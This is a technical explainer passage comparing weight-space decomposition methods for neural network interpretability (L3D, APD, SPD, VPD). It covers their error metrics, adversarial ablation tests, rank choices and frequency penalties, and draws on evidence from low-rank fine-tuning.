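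The compute figure probably makes the reconstruction look better than it is. The learning rate fell gradually over the full run, and a model partway through such a run usually has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there. A shorter run could therefore probably have reached a loss of 2.84 with less than 26.9 per cent of the compute.

Cross-entropy can also miss changes that KL divergence would detect. For example, it stays the same if ablation moves probability from one wrong token to another.

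Bushnaq and colleagues warn against training directly on the rounded masks or the importance values to improve these numbers. Doing so would easily produce near-perfect scores, but those scores would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. The lookup table could likewise reproduce every training output without capturing that computation.

### Adversarial masks and their limits

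VPD searches for the damaging ablations that random masks miss by adjusting the values of r with gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence. The search can weaken only the parts that the decomposition has marked as at least partly removable, so it would find no damaging ablations if the decomposition were perfect.

For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues started a fresh search on a batch of 128 sequences and used the same values of r for all of them.

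| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gives all 50,277 vocabulary tokens the same probability, whatever the text, would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original model. At 160 steps, the ablated model does worse than that because it gives almost no probability to tokens to which the original model gives high probability. Each figure is also only the largest error the search found in that many steps, so an adversarial error is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

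However, requiring full robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little interference to the output, and these contributions mostly cancel because their signs differ. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their total typically has a magnitude of about 0.3. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions and keeps the roughly 500 positive ones raises the total to 5, although no single circuit matters. To be robust to this adversary, a decomposition would have to mark all 1,000 circuits as important on every input, which would make its descriptions too long to use.

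The search therefore has to use the same r values across a batch. Interference differs between inputs, so a mask tuned to the noise on one sequence should have little effect on the others, while a systematic fault in the decomposition will affect many of them. Sharing r values also resembles practical use. For example, someone who removes the pieces involved in biology wants the edited model to keep working on all other subjects, and is unlikely to happen to pick a combination that exploits the noise in a particular sentence.

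Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people expect to perform. Still, interference is unlikely to explain the whole result at 160 steps, because those masks had to degrade reconstruction on 128 sequences at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much better is possible.

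Grouping rank-one pieces under a shared mask leaves the adversary fewer values to adjust, so grouping can lower the worst-case error without changing any weights.

### Percentages from different methods

An error of 1 per cent in the weights, an error of 19 per cent in the gradients and 82 per cent of compute recovered cannot be compared directly. Even two figures that are both called "error" can be calculated differently. L3D's formula divides one length by another without squaring them, whereas the SVD percentages in the example are shares of a squared total. A gradient error of 19 per cent by L3D's formula therefore leaves less than 4 per cent of the squared gradient unexplained.

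The same statistic can also mislead when it is compared across models. Bushnaq and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered 10 per cent of the pretraining compute after replacing a single layer of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. VPD recovers between 8 and 27 per cent, depending on the mask, while replacing all 24 decomposed matrices. This looks better, but they caution that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about as efficiently as each other. The same rise in loss corresponds to a larger percentage of compute in a model trained far into the flat part of its loss curve.

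A comparison between two ranks or two numbers of components is fair only if the network, data, error formula and ablation method are the same. If the masks are chosen adversarially, the search for them must also run for the same number of steps.

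## Setting the rank of each component

L3D fixes a low rank in advance, APD penalises high ranks, and SPD and VPD use only rank-one components. This choice determines how much memory the decomposition needs and affects whether one component can combine two unrelated functions.

### Fixing a low rank in advance

Chrisman and colleagues give two reasons for fixing a low rank in L3D. Learning full-rank directions would take an extremely large amount of computation, and a circuit used only on some inputs should have a lower rank than the whole network because it handles fewer features. The rank can differ between weight matrices, but within one matrix it is the same for every subnetwork.

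L3D was tested on two toy networks whose circuits should have rank one. On the five-input superposition network, its five rank-one subnetworks had weights almost parallel to the original weights. Some had all their signs reversed, because a direction and its opposite work equally well for reconstructing a gradient.

Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19 per cent gradient error to interference, which they expect to be weaker in larger networks because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

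The ten-input circuit-superposition network was trained to multiply its inputs by a matrix A of random numbers between 0 and 3, so a subnetwork that handles one input should contain the coefficients linking that input to the outputs. Ten rank-one subnetworks gave an error of 6.4 per cent. This drop in error fits the proposed explanation, although the task had changed as well as the size.

To check this, Chrisman and colleagues multiplied the weights along the strongest path through each subnetwork and compared the results with A. The estimates could match only up to a scale factor, because L3D rescales every subnetwork to length one. They accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the true coefficients (r² = 0.92). This is better evidence than a low gradient error, because it compares the contents of the subnetworks with values the researchers knew independently.

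In both tests, L3D started with the right rank and number of subnetworks, so the results don't show how to find the rank when it is unknown. Chrisman and colleagues say they chose their ranks "somewhat arbitrarily". They hope that theoretical work on how rank relates to interference and compressibility will lead to better choices.

Gradient error is not a reliable guide to the rank either, because a high error can come from other settings as well as from too low a rank. For a deeper toy network that squares each of its inputs, Chrisman and colleagues saw no reason to expect rank-one circuits, so they used five subnetworks of rank two. The error was 32 per cent. They think much of it probably arose because they had set L3D to keep only the strongest 10 per cent of subnetwork activations in each batch, which with five subnetworks is an average of half a subnetwork per input. The superposition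 network had five subnetworks and the same limit, so part of its 19 per cent error may have the same cause.

Setting the rank too high wastes memory but may do little other harm. L3D rebuilds a gradient by multiplying each subnetwork by a single number, so it can't use one part of a subnetwork without the rest. Suppose two unrelated jobs have gradients of equal size at right angles. A subnetwork that combined them equally could rebuild either gradient with an error of 71 per cent at best, while two separate subnetworks could rebuild both exactly. Training should therefore favour separate subnetworks even when the rank is high enough to combine them.

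A fixed rank works less well for a matrix that contains jobs of different ranks. If one job needs rank one and another needs rank 50, L3D has to approximate or break up the larger job when the rank is set to one. Setting the rank to 50 instead multiplies the storage needed for every piece of the matrix by 50.

### Allowing full rank and penalising it

APD lets training find the rank of each component. Braun and colleagues would ideally minimise the total rank of the components in use on each input. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero, and a count of this kind changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it gradually. They therefore use a smooth substitute:

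L(x) = Σ λᵖ

The sum runs over every singular value λ of every weight matrix in the components that are active on the input x, and p is between 0 and 1. If p were 0, every nonzero singular value would add 1 and the sum would equal the total rank.

Two matrices can have the same total squared weight but different ranks. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has rank one, while a matrix with two singular values of about 0.71 has the same total but rank two.

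| p | Penalty at rank one | Penalty at rank two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (for comparison) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (for comparison) | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.93 |

With p = 2, the penalty depends only on the total squared weight and is the same for both matrices. As p falls, the penalty for the second matrix approaches its rank.

A low p also makes the penalty act most strongly on small singular values. The slope of λᵖ is pλᵖ⁻¹, which for p = 0.5 is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes the smaller value towards zero ten times as hard, so the component loses the directions with small singular values first.

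However, the slope at λ = 1 is not zero, so the penalty also shrinks the directions the component needs. Braun and colleagues measured this shrinkage on two superposition networks by comparing each column of the original matrix with the matching column of the best-aligned component. Bushnaq and colleagues later repeated the measurement with SPD. In the table, a direction match of 1 means the columns are parallel, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

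| Network | APD direction match | APD length ratio | SPD direction match | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions, but its columns were about 11 and 7 per cent too short. Its components still added up to the original matrix, so the missing weight must have been in other components. Deleting one component would leave some of its function in place and slightly damage other functions.

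Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty conflicts with the requirement that the top components reproduce the output. The output contains interference noise, and they think each component may have learned small parts of other components' functions to reproduce that noise. In another toy network, they attribute much of the shrinkage to the top-k rule, which sometimes activated more components than there were inputs present. The penalty may therefore not be the only cause.

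In the SPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues blame the penalty more directly. If a component points in the right direction but is too short, other components have to make up the difference for the sum to be right, so APD's two goals conflict. SPD penalises the causal importance values instead of the size of the weights. These values can shrink too, but with less effect. A value of 0.95 means the test may weaken the subcomponent by up to 5 per cent, while its weights stay at full size.

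Memory is the bigger obstacle to using APD on real models because each component is as large as the network. Braun and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the resources APD needs grow with the square of the number of weights. The 24 matrices in the VPD language model hold about 28 million weights. VPD's 38,912 rank-one subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, and the same memory would hold only four APD components.

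The penalty also depends on how the network spreads a computation over its layers. APD sums the singular values of each matrix separately, so a computation that uses two layers can get a higher penalty than an equivalent one in a single layer. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure of simplicity that ignores this difference, but they don't have one.

APD's main attraction is that its components can have different ranks and span several layers without a separate merging step. So far, it has not achieved this on the toy networks that most needed it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on the superposition network with an identity matrix in the middle. On the network whose output matrix SPD identified as a single rank-50 component, APD split that matrix into 100 components, roughly one per input. They believe that SPD's answer is correct and that APD's mistake came from a poor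 choice of k. Several of them also developed APD, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Braun and colleagues proposed limiting components to low ranks to save memory. Their early experiments also suggested that forcing components to have rank one might reduce the number that partly performed a second function.

### Building up from rank one

SPD and VPD use rank-one pieces from the start, so there is no rank to choose and SPD needs no penalty on rank. Bushnaq and colleagues consider dropping that penalty an advantage because it leaves one fewer setting to tune.

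A high-rank component that spans several layers can also be represented as a group of subcomponents that are active together. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two more versions of the network with the rank-50 output matrix, spreading its neurons over two layers in one and three in the other. In the two-layer version, SPD found 50 subcomponents across the output matrices of both layers, all active on every input tested. In the three-layer version, which had one more neuron, it found 51. Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted each set as one component.

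Grouping the pieces was easy in the toy networks because their computations were known. In a language model, users have to merge the pieces themselves or interpret them one at a time. A user who skips the merging could mistake a single component for 50 uninterpretable ones.

A bad setting can also produce the wrong number of subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues set SPD's penalty on causal importance too high, the rank-50 matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, many with small importance values for several inputs. In the VPD work, they trace the extra splitting mainly to a technical fault that allowed masks to fall below zero. Fixing the fault removed most of the false splitting.

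The SPD paper mentions an alternative to starting from rank-one matrices, in which each basic piece includes one outer product from every matrix in the network. Such a piece could cover a computation that spans several layers without merging pieces, but it would need weights in every layer even for a computation that uses only one layer.

### When a rank-one piece does two jobs

Restricting pieces to rank one does not guarantee that each does only one job. Suppose that job A reads along a and job B reads along b, and both write along u. Their sum is

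uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ

which is a single outer product. The same happens when two jobs read along one direction and write along different ones. Rank cannot distinguish the combined piece from a piece that does a single job.

In the VPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The network uses only one circuit at a time. The circuits form groups of eight. Within each group, the circuits either all start from the same neurons or all end at the same neurons, so their sum is also a rank-one matrix.

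A decomposition could use either 64 pieces, one per circuit, or eight pieces, one per group. In both cases one piece is in use at a time, because a group's piece is needed exactly when one of its circuits is. SPD's importance penalty depends only on how much is in use, so it does not favour separating the circuits. Someone interpreting the eight pieces would find each one active in eight unrelated situations.

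Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some real VPD decompositions. A few subcomponents seemed to take part in multiple unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent took part in depended on whether the input had a strongly positive or negative dot product with the direction that the subcomponent reads.

A rank-one piece uvᵀ can do two jobs because it turns an input x into (v·x)u. A positive dot product moves the output along u, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. Suppose v = a − b, where a and b are perpendicular, inputs for job A lie along a, and inputs for job B lie along b. The piece then moves the output along u for A and the opposite way for B. It is the sum of uaᵀ and −ubᵀ, which could do the two jobs separately.

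This separation is not always possible. If the inputs for job B lie exactly along −a, any linear piece that responds to job A's inputs also responds to job B's, with the opposite sign. No division of the weights can then give each job its own piece, so an interpreter has to describe positive and negative activations separately.

### VPD's penalty on frequent use

To encourage separation where it is possible, VPD adds a penalty on pieces that are needed often. Suppose for simplicity that every causal importance value is exactly 0 or 1. Let t be the number of positions in a batch of text at which a piece is needed, and let f be the same number as a fraction of all positions. SPD's importance penalty is then the sum of f over all pieces. VPD keeps this penalty and adds

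F = Σ f log₂(1 + t)

Doubling how often a piece is used more than doubles its contribution to F, so one frequently used piece has a higher penalty than two pieces that split those uses between them.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this form mainly by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical argument for it based on description length. It asks how precisely one would have to write down a piece in order to use it:

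1. Storing the weights of a piece with b bits of precision introduces a rounding error δ, which is roughly proportional to 2⁻ᵇ.
2. Each time the model needs the piece, the rounding error changes the output. For small errors, the KL divergence rises by roughly a constant times δ^q, where q is a whole number such as 1 or 2.
3. If the model needs the piece t times, the total rise is roughly t times a constant times 2^(−qb).
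4. Keeping this total below a fixed limit requires b to be at least (1/q) log₂ t plus a constant.

A piece that the model needs more often must therefore be more precise. With q = 2, a piece that the model needs four times as often requires one extra bit. A description of what the model does at one position must include the pieces in use there, so a piece adds about f × b bits to the average description. Without constants, this is f log₂ t. The 1 inside VPD's logarithm is for numerical stability.

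The derivation assumes that a rounding error of a given size does equal harm for every piece and on every input that needs that piece. This is unlikely to be exactly true in a real network, so the argument supports a penalty that grows slightly faster than f but does not establish the exact formula.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained on batches of 64 sequences of 512 positions each, or 32,768 positions per batch. A piece used at half of these positions has t = 16,384. Since log₂ 16,384 = 14, its frequency penalty is 0.5 × 14 = 7. Two pieces that are each used at a quarter of the positions have t = 8,192 and a penalty of 0.25 × 13 = 3.25 each, or 6.5 together. The table adds the 64-circuit network, assuming that one circuit is used at each position and that all circuits are used equally often.

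| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, in use on half the positions | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Two pieces, each on a quarter | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Eight pieces, one per group of circuits | 1 | 12 |
| 64 pieces, one per circuit | 1 | 9 |

Each split leaves the importance penalty unchanged and lowers the frequency penalty. Dividing a piece into n pieces that share its uses equally, with no overlap, lowers the frequency penalty by f log₂ n.

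Splitting a single job between two pieces increases the penalty. If a piece in use on half the positions is split into two halves that the network always needs together, each half has a penalty of 7, so the total rises from 7 to 14. The importance penalty also doubles.

Jobs that sometimes occur together fall between these cases. Separating them lowers the frequency of each piece, but two pieces are then active whenever both jobs occur. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with a coefficient for the frequency penalty about half as large as the one for the importance penalty. With that ratio and this batch size, two jobs that each occur on a quarter of the positions have a lower total penalty as one piece if they coincide on more than about 3 per cent of all positions, or roughly one in nine of each job's occurrences. VPD's penalties therefore favour keeping two jobs together if they often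 coincide and fit into one rank-one matrix, even if they are unrelated.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the frequency coefficient too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several unrelated jobs. Raising it also pushes the model to use fewer subcomponents at a time, so users may have to lower the importance coefficient. The example shows why, since the frequency penalty for the subcomponent used at half the positions adds 3.5 to the total even at half weight, while the importance penalty adds 0.5.

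Batch size also matters, because t is a count, not a fraction. Doubling the batch adds 1 to the logarithm for any piece used reasonably often, which has the same effect as slightly raising the importance coefficient. Someone who changes the batch size may need to adjust both coefficients.

APD's penalty on singular values would also favour separating some of these combined pieces. If u, a and b are unit vectors and a and b are perpendicular, the combined piece u(a + b)ᵀ has a singular value of 1.41. With p = 0.5, its penalty is 1.19 each time it is active, compared with 1 for either separate piece. SPD dropped this penalty, which avoided the shrinkage but also removed an incentive to separate jobs. VPD's frequency penalty provides such an incentive without acting directly on the size of the weights.

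Bushnaq and colleagues say the frequency penalty worked well enough in practice, but they are not confident it is the best choice. Rank and frequency are only stand-ins for how simple a computation is, and they can mislead. For example, a 50-by-50 identity matrix just passes its input through, but if the network needed it at every position, its 50 rank-one pieces would have a frequency penalty of 50 × 15 = 750 on the batch above, compared with 9 for the 64 separate circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues say that finding a general measure of computational simplicity is an open problem, and they warn that rank may fail in other ways nobody has noticed yet.

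## Why low-rank components often do nearly as well as higher-rank ones

Chrisman and colleagues ran one experiment in which the components of a decomposition had a lower rank than the circuits they were meant to represent. They trained a toy network to output mixtures of its 30 inputs, much like their ten-input circuit-superposition network, but with the inputs divided into six groups of five. Either all five inputs in a group were active or none were, so they expected the network to have one circuit per group. They expected each circuit to have rank five because it connects five separate inputs to the outputs.

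Chrisman and colleagues allowed L3D eight subnetworks, two more than it should have needed, and tried several ranks. They found that rank-one subnetworks represented the network nearly as well as rank-five ones, though they only plot the losses and give no values in the text.

In the rank-three run, six subnetworks each matched one group. The other two were dead, meaning that top-k never selected them in the last pass through the data. Runs at higher and lower ranks found similar subnetworks, so the rank-one run doesn't seem to have made up for its low rank by splitting a group across spare subnetworks. Without spare subnetworks, though, training often got stuck at a poor solution.

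Chrisman and colleagues don't explain why rank one did so well, and the L3D experiments don't test any of the possible explanations below.

### The gradient for one input has rank one

L3D reconstructs gradients, and the gradient of a weight matrix for a single input vector can never have a rank above one. To see why, take a layer that computes y = Wx, and let D be the divergence between the network's output and the reference output. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ affects only yᵢ, and it changes yᵢ at a rate of xⱼ. By the chain rule,

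∂D/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ = ∂D/∂yᵢ

The whole gradient is therefore the outer product δxᵀ. This holds whatever the rank of W and however complicated the rest of the network, provided the network uses W only once per input.

A language model uses the same matrix at every position in the text, and the gradient is then a sum with one outer product per position:

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_Tx_Tᵀ

Its rank is at most T, the number of tokens. For the small story-writing model, Chrisman and colleagues used texts of 16 tokens, so no gradient of an attention matrix could have a rank above 16. Their settings allowed each subnetwork a rank of 25 in those matrices. A rank above 16 might still be useful if one subnetwork has to serve as a compromise between many gradients, but no single gradient needs it. (For a convolution, the sum has a term for every place where the filter touches the image. There are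 usually so many that the limit has no effect.)

In the grouped toy network, each input is a single vector, so every weight matrix has a rank-one gradient on every input. A rank-one subnetwork can therefore match any one of these gradients. But L3D has to use the same subnetwork every time a group is active, and can change only its strength. The five input values vary independently, so the input vector points in a somewhat different direction each time. The subnetwork that best fits many of these gradients can therefore have a higher rank, just as the average of two outer products can have rank two.

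A similar argument applies to the weights. For any single nonzero input x, the matrix

(Wx)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

has rank one and gives exactly the same output as W. A low-rank replacement that works on one input is therefore unremarkable. It becomes interesting only if the same few pieces also work on many other inputs.

### Inputs that point in similar directions

The training data may explain why one fixed piece was enough for a whole group. Chrisman and colleagues drew the active inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, and vectors with no negative entries all point in roughly the same direction. A short calculation (not from the L3D work) shows how strong this effect is.

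With five active inputs, the average of xᵢ² is 1/3, and the average of xᵢxⱼ for two different inputs is ½ × ½ = 1/4. The matrix of second moments has 1/3 along its diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are the average squared size of the inputs along five perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue is 4/3 along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and 1/12 along each of the other four directions. The five eigenvalues add up to 5/3, so the first direction holds 80 per cent of the squared size. Keeping only that direction leaves out the other 20 per cent, which is an error of about 45 per cent when measured as a length, since √0.2 is about 0.45.

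If the inputs range from −1 to 1 instead, the average product of two different inputs is zero. All five eigenvalues are then 1/3, so the best direction holds only 20 per cent of the squared size. Keeping only that direction leaves an error whose length is about 89 per cent of the original length.

These figures measure how well one direction summarises the inputs, but they don't compare ranks. If δ always pointed the same way, only x would vary in the gradient δxᵀ, and the best fixed piece would have rank one for both input ranges. A higher rank can help only if δ varies with x, which it probably does in the grouped network. For instance, when the reference input has no active groups, the output error is roughly proportional to the network's own output, which depends on x.

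In the simplest version of this, each of the five inputs drives its own output with equal strength, and the reference output is zero. The gradient is then proportional to xxᵀ. For a rank-one piece uuᵀ, where u has length one, the share of the squared gradient that the piece captures is

E[(u·x)⁴] / E[‖x‖⁴]

This is largest when all five entries of u have the same size. The table compares it with the best fixed piece of any rank, which has rank five in both cases.

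| Range of inputs | Captured at rank one | Captured at any rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| −1 to 1 | 9.5% | 20.0% |

With inputs between 0 and 1, raising a component's rank from one to five reduces the error, measured as a length, only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. Most of the error remains because the component has only one adjustable number, and raising the rank does not add another. With inputs between −1 and 1, the higher rank captures about twice as much, though a single component does badly at either rank.

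The calculation predicts that rank one should do nearly as well as rank five on data like that used for L3D, and that the gap should be wider for inputs centred on zero. Chrisman and colleagues used inputs between −1 and 1 for their squaring network, but those inputs did not switch on in groups, and the researchers varied the number of subnetworks there instead of comparing ranks.

A proper test would have to centre the coefficients that mix the inputs, as well as the inputs themselves, and remove the network's final ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zeros. In the circuit-superposition setup, these coefficients are drawn between 0 and 3, so they are all positive and also push the outputs towards a common direction. If the grouped network used the same range, then on average about 98 per cent of a group's squared output would lie along one direction with inputs between 0 and 1, and about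 80 per cent still would with inputs between −1 and 1. Centring only the inputs might therefore leave rank one looking better than the simple version predicts.

L3D's top-k setting could also have hidden a difference between ranks. With eight subnetworks, the usual limit of 10 per cent allows an average of only 0.8 subnetworks per input. If most of the error came from this limit or from interference between groups, the losses would be similar at every rank even if the circuits needed rank five.

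### Weights with more rank than the model uses

A trained network's weight matrices usually have close to full rank, since training starts from random numbers and rarely removes any direction completely. But the network may make little use of many of those directions, in which case a lower-rank decomposition can leave them out without changing the network's behaviour much.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model's 24 matrices. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so their combined rank is at most 18,432. VPD ended with 9,972 alive subcomponents, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million. Each subcomponent has rank one, so their combined rank is at most 54 per cent of that maximum. The proportion varies a lot between layers.

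| Layer | Largest possible rank | Alive subcomponents | Alive as a share of that rank | In use per matrix at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,608 | 3,709 | 80% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 4,608 | 848 | 18% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4,608 | 1,943 | 42% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 4,608 | 3,472 | 75% | 15.3 |
| All | 18,432 | 9,972 | 54% | 8.5 |

Layer 1 has by far the fewest alive subcomponents. Its query matrix has 15, its key matrix 48, its output matrix 97 and its value matrix 226. The query-key matrix of each of the six attention heads could have a rank of up to 128 in this model, but having 15 query subcomponents limits it to 15. The subcomponents extend across all the heads, so on the query side all six heads read the same 15 directions out of a possible 768.

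Some behaviour in this layer depends heavily on a single subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues found that ablating one of the layer's query subcomponents greatly reduced attention to nearby earlier words, while ablating most of the others changed average attention very little. Several heads contribute to this attention to recent words, and one of them attends mostly to the previous word. Bushnaq and colleagues trace the behaviour to an interaction between two rank-one pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which is a simpler mechanism than someone examining whole heads might have expected.

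The alive count doesn't reliably estimate how much rank the model needs, because the model predicts text worse when only the subcomponents marked as important are on. The drop might come from removing directions that VPD treats as dead, or from switching off alive subcomponents at positions where they are needed. Removing only the dead subcomponents and keeping every alive one on would help separate these possibilities, but the main results don't include that test.

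The number of subcomponents can also be reduced much less in the first and last layers, where the alive ones amount to 80 and 75 per cent of the largest possible rank. The 15 query subcomponents in layer 1 are therefore not typical of the whole model.

A narrower set of inputs should need fewer directions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* applies this idea by decomposing only the machinery that handles chosen inputs, which range from single prompts to large subtasks. Everything else goes into one high-rank catch-all component. The method produced reproducible circuits in language models and extracted a submodel for CSS. This supports the view that a particular task can run on a small set of simple components. It doesn't show that the rest of the model is low-rank, because the method leaves the catch-all component undecomposed.

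### Evidence from low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers have much more experience with low rank in fine-tuning, where they continue training a finished model to change its behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021, freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. For a feed-forward matrix the size of those in the VPD model, a rank-one change takes 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million.

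Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the weight change. Its updates are built from the outer products for every token in every batch, which can quickly add up to a full-rank change. If a low-rank change works equally well, the useful part of the full change probably lies along a few directions, or else many different changes would work and some of them have low rank.

Most of the earlier work used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that this work consistently found diminishing returns from higher ranks. The usual explanation is that adapting a trained model requires changing its weights in only a few independent directions. Many of the newer results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones.

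The clearest rank-one result comes from *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), in which researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to behave more safely without losing its ability to reason. They applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers at different ranks and saved several versions of the model over ten passes through the data. Rank one was enough for the best performance in both safety and reasoning. They suggest this may be because safety behaviour often depends on a single direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with refusing requests.

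A rank-one change to every feed-forward matrix adds one outer product to each, so the change to the whole model consists of many rank-one pieces spread over many layers. The result shows that a rank-one change to each matrix was enough, but not how many matrices had to change together.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. The lab had expected this from information theory, because a reward that only marks each attempt as right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per attempt, much less than training on every word of a correct answer. Results also depended on which matrices were adapted, and were worse when LoRA was applied only to attention matrices, even when a higher rank made up for the smaller number of trained parameters.

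*ETR* (2026) directly compares ranks for a method that rewards models for reasoning more efficiently. Accuracy is an average over four benchmarks.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.01% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 68.04% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 67.76% |
| Full fine-tuning | 67.98% |

Rank 32 matched full fine-tuning and produced shorter reasoning, averaging 2,745 tokens compared with about 3,020. Rank 16 was about three points less accurate than full fine-tuning. More than half of that gap comes from one benchmark, on which rank 16 scored 46.67 per cent and full fine-tuning 53.33 per cent, so the usual loss in accuracy at rank 16 may be smaller than three points.

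The 2026 survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes other successes. One project used LoRA-based reinforcement learning to substantially improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for about $9. In another, training a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA on human feedback matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning.

But low rank does not work for every task. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) studies models trained for multi-step procedures, such as booking travel or processing an insurance claim. After finding that LoRA failed on travel booking, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on two more tasks. An AI judge scored 200 results for each setting on several criteria. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on every criterion, and the table shows the average difference.

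| Task | Training conversations | Gap at rank 32 | Gap at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom support | 6,264 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Insurance claims | 2,700 | 2.17 | 1.93 |

Going from rank 32 to rank 128 quadruples the number of trained parameters, but it closed only about 7 per cent of the gap with full fine-tuning for Zoom support and 11 per cent for insurance claims. Rank 128 scored 2.10 on completing the insurance task, and full fine-tuning scored 4.47.

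This is strong evidence that low-rank training can fail, but it doesn't prove that the required change has a high rank. LoRA may have had more trouble finding a good low-rank change. A more direct test would be to take the change that full fine-tuning made to each matrix, use the SVD to cut it to rank 128, and run the resulting model. If the model still followed the procedure, a rank-128 change would be enough, and LoRA's failure would be due to its training.

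High ranks can cause training problems. *Structure Over Scale* examines GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. When training started without a preparatory supervised stage, performance could collapse abruptly if the LoRA rank was too high. Thinking Machines Lab did not see high ranks collapse in its setup. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the disagreement to a combination of training choices, including batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule, and does not claim that there is one rank at which LoRA breaks down. Where high ranks do collapse, a low rank may do better because it is easier to train, even if a high rank could represent a better solution.

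The fine-tuning results support low-rank components only indirectly. LoRA adds a change to a model that already has most of the skills it needs, and the model still relies mostly on its original weights. For example, a small change can be enough to make a model refuse a request, even if understanding the request requires a lot of computation. We can't infer the rank of the weights used for that computation from the rank of the change.

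The comparison is closest for L3D, because its subnetworks are directions for changing the weights. Chrisman and colleagues suggest freezing a model's original weights and fine-tuning only along combinations of selected subnetworks, but they have not tried it. Testing this with subnetworks of different ranks would show whether rank-one subnetworks are also nearly as useful as higher-rank ones for changing the model.

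### A matrix that needs its full rank

In SPD's toy network with an identity matrix in the middle, low-rank pieces cannot replace a high-rank computation. Bushnaq and colleagues write the network as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

Here W compresses the inputs, I is the identity matrix, Wᵀ reconstructs the inputs and b is a bias. They tested a version that compresses five inputs into two numbers and a larger one that compresses 40 inputs into ten.

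SPD split the smaller identity matrix into two subcomponents and the larger one into ten, one for each dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues had expected almost all of these to be needed on every input. In both networks, SPD also found one subcomponent of W for each input. These pointed in the right directions, and on average their lengths were within about 1 per cent of the originals in the smaller network and 3 per cent in the larger.

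A low-rank approximation does badly here because all the singular values of an identity matrix are 1, so no direction matters more than another. The best rank-one approximation of the 10-by-10 identity keeps only 10 per cent of its squared weight. In the smaller network, a rank-one matrix would flatten the pentagon formed by the five compressed inputs onto a line. If one corner lies on that line, the other four merge in pairs, and the network would produce the same output for both inputs in each pair.

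Giving each input its own rank-one piece of the identity matrix doesn't work either. Let w₁ to w₅ be vectors of length one pointing to the corners of the pentagon. The five pieces wᵢwᵢᵀ each pass their own input through at full strength, but they add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Multiplying each piece by 0.4 makes the sum correct:

0.4w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.4w₂w₂ᵀ + … + 0.4w₅w₅ᵀ = I

But each piece alone now passes its input through at only 40 per cent strength, and the other four have to supply the rest. SPD would therefore have to count pieces belonging to absent inputs as important, so using five pieces instead of two has no advantage. Bushnaq and colleagues use this network to argue that requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights protects a decomposition from feature splitting.

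The same toy network shows why L3D's success with low-rank components may not carry over to SPD. For a single input, the gradient with respect to the identity matrix is still an outer product, δhᵀ, where h is the compressed vector. L3D does not require its subnetworks to add up to the original weights, so it could use a separate rank-one subnetwork for each of the five inputs. These could reconstruct the gradients well when one input is active at a time, even though the full matrix performs a rank-two operation. Chrisman and colleagues did not run L3D on this network.

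## Setting the number of components and how many may be active

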